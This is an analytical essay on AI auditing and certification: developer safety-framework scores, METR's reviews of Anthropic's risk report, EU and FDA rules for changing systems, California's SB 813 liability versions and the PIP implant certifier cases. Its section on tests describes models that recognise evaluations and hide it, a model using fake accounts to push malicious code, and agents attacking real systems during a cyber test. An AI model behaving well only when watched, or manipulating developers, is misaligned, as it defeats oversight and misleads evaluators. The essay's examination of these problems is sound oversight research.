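None of the three would override stronger state laws. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent third-party audits. Government evaluators might not count as independent third parties, in which case the largest developers would need both a government evaluation and an independent audit.

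### How ready the developers are

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

| What the framework commits the company to | Highest score | Other results |
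|---|---|---|
| Measures against losing control of a model | 30% (OpenAI) | The median was 6% |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven companies scored 0% |
| External audit or review | 90% (G42) | Often limited in scope |
| Numerical limits for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company gave one, such as a maximum rate at which users get round the safeguards |
| No interference with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All 12 scored 0% |

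The study calls the first row "assurance processes", using "assurance" in a narrower sense than usual. This area was among the weakest, and it concerns one of the three kinds of catastrophe in the Illinois act.

The wording of the frameworks matters to an auditor as much as the scores. Anthropic's framework specified how often the company would evaluate its models, measured both in time and in growth in computing, so an auditor could check whether it kept to the schedule. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, so it could comply without ever shutting a system down.

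Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks said, and a company may do more or less than it has written down, so the scores don't show which company is safest. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. They also acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. Still, the low scores suggest that an auditor could hold these companies to little. A company that copied the best commitment any rival had made on each point would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

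#### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's August report gives a better idea of what an expert outsider can and can't establish. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is much like a safety case. The section bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists what could undermine them.

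Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

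The conclusion that "the risk is low" is much less reassuring than it sounds because it rests on the model's limited ability. This argument gets weaker with every more capable model, and developers release several a year. If it had rested on safeguards instead, some of it might still have applied to the next release.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Although Anthropic could have vetoed publication, it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers cannot know about reviews that a company has vetoed.

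METR had better terms for its second review, which concerned models that speed up research, including AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

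This disagreement would make an audit in Illinois harder. If crossing a threshold triggers extra duties, the auditor must decide whether the model crossed it before judging whether the company followed its framework. Reviewers with unusually good access could say only that the model had plausibly crossed it. A compliance audit may therefore require technical judgement about the model, and an auditor who lacks that judgement would have to accept the company's answer.

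METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's earlier report, the February edition. It found that the section on automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### When a model suspects a test

Testing the model is also a problem because, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) also finds that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

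Models may not disclose that they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and behave differently in use, and that such deception will become harder to detect as models improve.

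Suppose, for example, that a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks of some kind, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, an assessor would see about four failures instead of 20, and would report a failure rate of 0.4%.

A perfect result is also weaker evidence when the model recognises some of the tests. 1,000 tests without a failure normally support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, by the calculation in the section on sample sizes. Here only the 200 or so unrecognised tests count, so the limit is about 1.5%. If the model recognised 98% of tests, only 20 would count and the limit would be about 14%. The assessor doesn't know which tests count. Adding more tests of the same kind lowers the limit slowly, and not at all if the model recognises every one.

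This is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. A model that is equally suspicious in ordinary use would also behave the same in both settings. The problem is a difference between testing and ordinary use, which a test alone can't measure.

During an evaluation by AISI, a government tester, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they were aware of the test. Good behaviour in the same test would not settle the question, because a model could behave well for either reason.

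More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can also do real damage. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. The institute had resumed most of its testing by October. The precautions were necessary, but a closely guarded test environment may look less like the real world to a model.

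Assessors can put more weight on records of models' ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But the developer holds those records, and somebody has to find the bad behaviour among millions of harmless conversations.

### Private auditors, government examiners or no certificate yet

Supporters of private auditors, such as the Transparency Coalition, cite accounting as a precedent. The Coalition argues that the big accounting firms risk their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing Enron's. But Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, and its reputation suffered only after investors had lost their money. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by banning them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Illinois has adopted private auditing for AI developers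 but has not created a similar board to inspect the auditors.

Private firms can still do a good deal of the auditing, because checking whether a company kept its records and followed its own rules is ordinary audit work. Desai argues that these firms need both people who understand models and people who understand controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold supports her argument.

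A government examiner can run the same tests on every company's models and can use secret information about weapons that no private firm should have. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading models before and after release and works with the country's cybersecurity centre. Public bodies make mistakes too, as AISI's own incident shows, but AISI reported the incident and stopped the tests. The United States would also have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well.

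Others think certification is premature until the methods improve. METR's reviews are strong evidence for this view, because capable reviewers with inside information could not rule out misalignment. The view is a convincing objection to any certificate that calls a frontier model safe, but a less convincing one to audits, since an auditor can truthfully report that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, even if the test was imperfect.

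For now, it is probably best to divide the work between private auditors and government. Private auditors could check companies against their frameworks, and a public body could inspect the auditors. Government examiners could test models for the most dangerous abilities and publish what they can, without certifying that any model is safe. They would need a legal right to see unreleased models and to publish without the developer's permission. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as Jurkovic and colleagues.

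## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

Other AI systems besides frontier models also change soon after an assessment. A certificate describes one version of a system working in stated conditions, and both the version and the conditions may be different a year later.

Suppose the X-ray company from earlier sections retrains its software on a year of new X-rays. The old and new versions each miss 50 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test, but not necessarily the same 50. The new version could miss 20 that the old one caught, and the identical scores wouldn't show it. The company can still use its list of hazards, but not its old test results.

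A supplier can also change the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The employer did not make the change and may not know about it. The vendor can reuse its test cases but has to rerun them all.

The people a system is used on can change even when its software does not. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, describes a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then affects mostly older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the data behind the system. The old test results are still true of the population they came from, but the hospital is now treating a different one.

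### The EU's test for a substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after the system goes on sale or into use counts as substantial if it meets two conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

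Under the European Commission's published article on conformity assessment, this duty applies even if only the current user will keep using the system. A customer who makes such a modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr notes that the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require the new assessment to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

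Schnurr applies the test to a tool that a vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | What decides whether it is substantial |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses the tool for promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Likely to be substantial unless the first assessment covered it |
| The employer uses it for every job it advertises | Whether ranking managers is a new purpose or more of the old one |
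| The employer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Whether errors shift between groups of applicants, and whether the vendor planned for that |
| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Whether the first assessment anticipated the swap |

Only the first has a fairly clear answer. The Act's wording adds to the doubt because its definition covers a change that affects compliance, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Almost any update may affect compliance, so a literal reading of the recital would require reassessment after routine maintenance. The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on the subject, but they had not been published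 when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that anyone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and that the Commission assumes a modification is significant when it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission set this threshold high and expects few modifiers to cross it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The test is easy to apply, but computing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A company that fine-tunes a model with a thousandth of the original computing is far below the threshold, but if it sells the result as a credit-scoring tool, it still has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

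#### Changes planned in advance

For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes any planned change, so a company that retrains its model by hand every quarter can probably rely on that definition instead.

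This gives providers a reason to write broad plans. A provider might write that it will replace the underlying model whenever a better one appears, then claim that every later swap was planned. If the provider assesses itself, no outsider reviews the plan. An authority may reject the claim after the new version has ranked thousands of applicants.

Small updates can also add up. If each of 12 monthly updates lowers the X-ray tool's catch rate by half a percentage point, the rate falls from 95% to 89% in a year, although no single update looks substantial. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on the combined effect, weighed against the extra burden. Comparing every update with the certified version instead of the previous one would be less work. Otherwise, Schnurr wants the rules to exempt routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their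 products. That seems right, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

Even a planned update can make another company's product perform worse. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its scores, making them more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so it may get worse at detecting when a patient is deteriorating. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification. Since the hospital connected the two systems, it should probably require the second to be retested whenever the first changes.

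*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) helps when a change made by one company affects another. A provider and the supplier of its AI model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A sensible agreement would require the supplier to give notice before changing or retiring the model. When a customer modifies a system in a way that makes the customer its new provider, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Schnurr found no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification.

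### When two versions are the same system

Ferrario asks when a changed system is still the same system, which is the philosophical question behind these rules. He counts it as the same if it has the same function, has to meet the same standards (for accuracy, fairness and so on), and meets them equally well.

The triage system in his example probably fails this test. After the outbreak, the provider retrained it every night for about a month, added fairness constraints and introduced a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers made their own changes. Accuracy held steady and the provider insisted that nothing essential had changed, but the explanations became useless for talking to patients' families, and some clinicians stopped trusting the system.

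Ferrario accepts that the AI Act has a mechanism for change over time, although it specifies only when a system has become a new one. He sees the real gap as the lack of a test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. The triage provider had sold licences to 12 institutions. If engineers at each one adjust their copy, and one copy harms a patient, an authority has to decide whether the other 11 need the same repair.

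Ferrario's remedy is to combine the separate measures into one overall level of trustworthiness, and to consider reassessment when a system drops to a lower level. He argues, reasonably, that separate limits would set off too many alarms. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. But in a single score, better results for most patients could offset worse results for the oldest. A certifier could set fixed limits for the few failures that matter most and combine the rest. Ferrario presents his remedy as a way of thinking about audits and has not tested it as a procedure.

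### The FDA's change control plans

American device regulators review planned changes before they happen. A manufacturer applying for any of the three main FDA authorisations can include a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the FDA's 2025 edition keeps:

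- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and says how it will reduce the risks.

Suppose the X-ray company's plan describes retraining the model up to four times a year on new X-rays from the same three scanners (the figures here are invented). The protocol requires a hidden test with 1,000 collapsed lungs in standing patients and 500 in patients X-rayed at the bedside. A new version must catch at least 962 of the first group and 462 of the second, which would show with 95% confidence that it meets the limits of 95% and 90%. Its false alarm rate must stay below 5.6%. The company will then release the update to two hospitals two weeks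 before the rest, and keep the old version ready. The main risk identified in the impact assessment is that the model gets better on standing patients and worse at the bedside, so the protocol tests the two groups separately.

The first retrained version catches 970 and 471, with false alarms at 5.1%. The company records the results and releases it without asking the FDA. The second catches 980 but only 440 at the bedside. The plan covers this kind of change, but this version fails the protocol, so the company can't release it.

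Suppose the company wants to install a larger model that also drafts a sentence for the radiologist's report. The new model detects more collapsed lungs than any earlier version, but the plan doesn't cover written reports, and the protocol has no test for a sentence that names the wrong lung. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* says that a manufacturer generally needs a new submission when a software change could significantly alter safety and effectiveness. This change could, so the company has to apply again.

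The FDA's approach is better than letting a provider approve its own plan, because an outsider reads the protocol while there is still time to object. But the reviewers approve a method rather than each result, so the protocol should limit how many times the manufacturer can retry. The plan also covers only what the manufacturer changes, so it won't show when hospitals start seeing different patients.

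### Re-audits, retests and monitoring

| | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-audit | Neglected procedures, missing records, staff who have left | Anything that goes wrong and harms people between visits |
| Retest at every release | Faults in the provider's own updates, before anyone uses them | Changes in patients, users and connected systems |
| Continuous monitoring with incident reports | Gradual decline and unexpected accidents in real use | Errors that nobody recognises as errors |

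How long a fault lasts depends on how often the system is tested and how likely each test is to find the fault. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment and each test has a 60% chance of finding it. The fault then lasts about 61 weeks on average with annual tests and about 15 weeks with quarterly tests. Both figures assume that the chance stays at 60% even after earlier tests have missed the fault, but if the tests are identical, they may never find it.

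The AIUC-1 certification scheme for AI agents uses quarterly retesting. Desai reports that AIUC, the company behind it, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer it together with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls. She calls this a promising step, but her own company provides services of the kind she describes, and the other accounts come from the two organisations that launched the offer. Quarterly testing is better than annual testing for products that change this fast, but an agent updated every two weeks will still go through about six versions between tests. A buyer can also learn little about the tests from the schedule alone, and should ask how many agents have failed a retest and what happened to their certificates.

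Testing every release would close that gap, but it would require many fresh cases. If the X-ray company released 26 versions a year and needed 299 fresh urgent cases for each, it would use up 7,774 a year. It would probably reuse old cases instead, and its developers would gradually learn what the test contains. Full tests for large changes and shorter ones for small changes would be a reasonable compromise.

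Monitoring needs an alarm threshold, and a lower threshold detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose hospitals find 100 collapsed lungs a month, and the tool normally misses 5% of them. An alarm set at ten misses a month would go off by chance about once every three years. If the miss rate doubled, that alarm would have a 55% chance of going off in any given month. Setting it at eight misses would raise the chance to 79%, but would also cause a false alarm about every eight months. For a tool that affects emergency patients, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting.

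These figures depend on a radiologist reading every X-ray, which reveals most of the tool's misses. A hiring tool's mistakes mostly stay hidden, so it needs more retesting. The Commission's guidance on how providers should plan their monitoring under the AI Act has been delayed. Ferrario expected a template in February 2026, but the European Union has since set a deadline of September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

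### Suspending a certificate

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body in the EU must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate it issued if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements. The action must be proportionate to the problem, and the body need not take it if the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies* adds that the body must report the decision to the national authority that oversees it.

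Besides the risk of losing a client, a certifier may hesitate because a suspension suggests that its first assessment was wrong. The contract should therefore name the triggers in advance. For the X-ray tool, they might be:

- a miss rate above the agreed limit for two months running;
- the release of a version that neither the plan nor a new assessment covers;
- a serious injury of a kind that the assurance case did not consider;
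- a provider that stops sending monitoring data.

Self-assessed systems have no certificate to suspend, so a market surveillance authority or the AI Office has to order them off the market. The AI Office must first notify the national authority concerned. The AI Office can instead accept binding promises from the company, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company breaks them.

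Switching off a faulty system can do more harm than leaving it on. In the hospital from the section on assurance cases, 200 X-rays are waiting and the radiologist spends two minutes on each. If the tool's catch rate has fallen to 88%, she reaches the collapses it catches after about 16 minutes on average, and those it misses after about 216. The average wait for a patient with a collapse is then about 40 minutes, compared with about 200 without the tool. These patients are better off with the faulty version while the company repairs it, unless the radiologist trusts the tool so much that she overlooks what it doesn't flag.

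A certifier in this position should restrict the certificate, for example by excluding the scanner that causes the trouble, and make sure the hospitals know. It could also require the company to go back to the last version that passed, but going back won't work if the patients have changed rather than the software, or if a supplier has retired the old model. But if a system that prescribes drugs with nobody checking starts to miss dangerous cases, the certifier should stop it at once. Hospitals, employers and welfare offices need a way to work without their AI for a few weeks, and they should test it in advance.

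Users can also lose a certificate because the certifier is found unfit, even if nothing is wrong with the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* sets out what happens when a notified body's designation is suspended or withdrawn. The body must tell its clients within ten days. The authority must keep the body's files available, work out which certificates are affected and report to the Commission within three months. Clients may then need another certifier, and there may be none for biometric systems in late 2026.

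## Deciding what a certificate counts for in law

How much a company minds losing its certificate depends on what the certificate was worth to it. Lawmakers can give a certificate several different legal effects, and many laws combine more than one.

| Effect | What the company gains | What happens if the certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | It can enter the market | An unsafe product goes on sale |
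| Presumed compliance | Authorities assume it obeys the law unless they can show otherwise | Regulators act later, or not at all |
| Protection in lawsuits | Injured people find it harder to win damages | The injured bear the cost themselves |
| Public contracts or insurance | It can bid for government work or pay lower premiums | Public services buy a bad product, or an insurer charges too little |
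| Publicity | It can advertise the certificate | Some buyers trust a product they should have tested |

Under the EU's AI Act, some biometric systems need a notified body's certificate before they can go on sale, and a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. In California, registration gives an auditor little more than publicity.

Giving certificates stronger legal effects gives companies more reason to seek them, but it also makes a wrong certificate more harmful. If a company can use its certificate only in advertising, a careful hospital can still run its own tests, and an injured patient can still sue. If the certificate blocks lawsuits, the patient loses that remedy because of somebody else's mistake. A company with more at stake will also press its certifier harder for a pass.

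### SB 813's three versions

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI. The versions of the bill that CalMatters reproduces show three different legal effects:

- **A defence to liability (March 2025).** A defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that the AI had a certificate when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.
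- **A rebuttable presumption (May 2025).** The court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could overturn that assumption with evidence.
- **Evidence (enacted in September 2026).** An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI.

#### One injury claim

Suppose the X-ray company from earlier sections has its tool certified in California. The tool misses a collapsed lung on an X-ray taken at a patient's bedside, the radiologist notices the collapse hours later, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient can prove that three hospitals had warned the company about missed bedside cases, that the company delayed the repair, and that his own hospital knew about the problem. He sues both the company and the hospital.

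Under the March 2025 version, he loses his case against the company. The company was careless to put off the repair, but it didn't intend to hurt him. The hospital would probably escape liability too, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read the defence as covering anyone who used a certified system.

Under the May 2025 version, the court starts by presuming that the company was careful, but the three warnings are good evidence that it wasn't. The presumption doesn't help the hospital, because this version protected only developers. A patient who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would probably have mattered most to patients who couldn't get a company's internal records.

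Under the enacted law, the company can tell the jury about its audit. The patient can reply that the auditor examined the company's internal controls, not how well the tool reads bedside X-rays. The jury then weighs the audit with the other evidence. The clause refers to an audit that was performed, whether or not the company passed it, so the patient might also be able to use a critical report against the company.

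#### The arguments over immunity

Supporters of the bill's early versions wanted to give developers a reason to volunteer for certification. According to the bill's findings, less risk of litigation would encourage investment, and legal incentives would make compliance a competitive advantage. A group of academics and civil society experts added that government agencies struggle to regulate a technology that changes so fast, and that independent experts could keep their standards up to date. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

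The Judiciary Committee's staff objected that the defence gave "near total immunity". In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software that drives its cars, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The defence would also discourage users of certified AI from looking for dangers, because a company that doesn't know about a danger is hard to accuse of intentional harm. The staff also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, and noted that the only sanction for a bad certifier was losing its designation.

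A coalition of consumer, children's and technology groups gave the example of an armed drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. The developer would keep its protection even if the state was already taking steps to remove the certifier's designation.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so had a stake in the outcome, made what seems the best argument. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed good safety practice, so a company certified to a demanding standard can say so in court without a special law. A certificate based on a weak standard shouldn't protect the company.

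Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed the bill, despite the immunity it offered. They disliked its vague terms and feared that it would exclude industry from the certifying bodies.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with the presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The bill then stalled for the rest of 2025, and a rewrite in January 2026 dropped the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included the current clause in its July 2026 amendments.

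#### What each version would be worth

An invented example shows why this compromise was hard. Suppose the X-ray company expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, and certification costs $300,000 a year. The tool has a fault that its certifier missed. Repairing it would cost $400,000 a year and prevent 60% of the injuries. The full defence would defeat every claim, the presumption would defeat half, and the evidence clause would defeat a tenth.

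| Version | Damages the certificate saves | Worth paying $300,000 for? | Damages the repair then saves | Worth paying $400,000 for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $1,000,000 | Yes | $0 | No |
| Presumption | $500,000 | Yes | $300,000 | No |
| Evidence | $100,000 | No | $540,000 | Yes |

The two stronger versions give companies a reason to get certified but remove their financial reason to fix what the certifier missed. The enacted version keeps the financial reason to fix problems, but companies will need some other reason to hire an auditor, such as customers who insist on it.

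The Business Software Alliance, the software lobby, still thought the enacted clause went too far. It warned that courts could in practice come to expect voluntary audits. The law says that failing to follow one of its standards does not by itself create liability, but a patient's lawyer could still ask why a company never hired an auditor. That pressure may be useful, since the law itself does little to push companies toward audits.

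### The PIP breast implants

None of these versions of SB 813 makes the certifier pay for a wrong certificate. European courts have argued about this kind of liability for more than a decade in cases involving the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

PIP had approval to sell breast implants filled with a particular silicone gel. From late 2002 it fraudulently used an unauthorised gel, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). The French authorities established the fraud in 2010. About 30,000 women in France had the implants, and more than 18,000 had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The reinsurer Gen Re put the number of potential claimants worldwide at more than 400,000.

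#### What the certifier checked

PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It examined the implants' design file and audited PIP's quality system, but was not routinely required to test the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules. PIP hid the unauthorised gel during these visits.

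The evidence was in PIP's purchase orders, which the auditors used to check raw materials. In its main ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) noted that from 2002 PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making, and that in 2004 it bought none. The auditors also found repeated problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The auditors came from TÜV's French subsidiary, which had done business with PIP since 1997 and set the fee that PIP paid for certification.

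TÜV Rheinland replied that a notified body's job is not to uncover fraud, and that it never had any sign that the implants might not comply. In court, it argued that the purchase orders were harder to interpret than they looked, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and an auditor would have had to allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also cited an official report which found that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007.

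The argument about stock might explain a small shortfall, but it is much less convincing for a whole year without purchases, especially after PIP had bought too little in the years before.

#### The 2017 ruling and what followed

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, got her implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud was discovered. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what a notified body has to do.

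In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies were meant to protect the devices' end users, but that national law determined when those users could claim damages.

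National courts then reached opposite results.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not liable |
| June 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Schmitt's final appeal dismissed |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling overturned |
| February 2020 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Another claim sent back to a lower court |
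| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | TÜV not liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court | Liability confirmed |
| September 2023 | Darmstadt regional court | Last German claim dismissed |

The Paris judges found that by September 1, 2006, TÜV had enough warning signs to justify a surprise visit. PIP hid its orders for industrial gel only during audits, so such a visit would have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation agreed, and sent one distributor's claim to another court because the gel purchases had looked suspicious before 2006. In an earlier ruling, summarised on justice.fr (2021), an appeal court reasoned similarly that comparing gel purchases with the number of implants would have revealed the mismatch and warranted surprise inspections.

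Many of the women in the Paris case received a first payment of €3,000 for the violation of their right to health and another €3,000 for anxiety. Women outside the EU could also claim, because the CE mark had given them confidence in the implants. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two more French rulings from 2024 on the certifier's liability.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020) held that patients had no claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP. But it accepted that a notified body's legal duties protect patients, so a claim for breaching those duties was possible in principle. None succeeded, according to the defendant's own account, TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). It counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour and reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

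A woman's chance of compensation therefore depended largely on where she sued, even though the audits were the same. Judges can disagree about what counts as a warning sign, so a duty to act on warning signs is less clear than it sounds.

The manufacturer, PIP, had insurance that covered only harm in French territory. Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* that in 2020 the EU court found this limit was not unlawful discrimination by nationality. Gen Re thought PIP's lack of cover was probably one reason so many patients sued the certifier.

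### What certifiers should owe the public

An AI company could deceive its certifier, as PIP did, by submitting one version of its model for certification and giving customers another. The certifier of the X-ray tool could check for this by asking a few hospitals which version they run, or by sending test images through an ordinary customer's account without telling the company. These checks require little work, so the certifier could do them routinely rather than wait for a warning sign.

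The argument for certifiers owing a duty to the public is that patients rely on the certificate but have no contract with the certifier. If patients can't sue, a careless certifier risks only its reputation and its designation. Even the business groups that opposed California's auditing bills asked that auditors face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

A right to sue is worth little if the certifier can't pay. If all 400,000 potential PIP claimants received €3,000 each, the total would be €1.2 billion. A certifier that charged €50,000 per assessment would need the fees from 24,000 assessments to cover it. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability, but it doesn't set an amount. SB 813 doesn't require the auditors designated under it to have insurance.

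Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing that something harmed them, and rejected job applicants usually don't know. For uses like hiring, fines from a regulator would work better, for example when a certifier ignores complaints or passes a system that clearly fails a random re-examination.

#### The risk of too few certifiers

The main objection to holding certifiers liable is that they would leave the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certifier makes €5,000 profit on a €50,000 assessment, and one certificate in 1,000 leads to a €20 million judgement against it. Judgements would then cost it an average of €20,000 per assessment, so it would have to raise its fee to €70,000 to keep the same profit, or stop offering assessments. If the law capped its liability at €2 million, the average cost would be €2,000, and it could keep its fee at €50,000 and still make €3,000.

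For AI, nobody knows whether the figure is one certificate in 1,000 or one in 100, so insurers may assume the worse figure or refuse cover. The EU is already short of notified bodies for AI. Large groups could bear the risk more easily than the small specialist firms that understand models best. Certifiers that stayed in the market might also turn away unusual products, including some that would help people.

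This is a good argument against making certifiers pay for every wrong certificate, but a weaker one against making them pay for carelessness. A certifier can protect itself by reading the purchase orders, or their AI equivalent, and following up on what it finds. For the first years, it would be sensible to make certifiers liable for negligence up to a cap and require them to carry insurance up to that amount. The cap should not apply to a certifier that knowingly ignored a warning.

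A cap does not fully compensate some victims; in the example, it covers only €2 million of a €20 million loss. The manufacturer should therefore remain liable for the whole amount and, unlike PIP, carry insurance wherever it sells. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected the manufacturer as well. The patient with brain damage would have had only a possible claim against the certifier, on uncertain legal grounds, with no guarantee that the certifier could pay.
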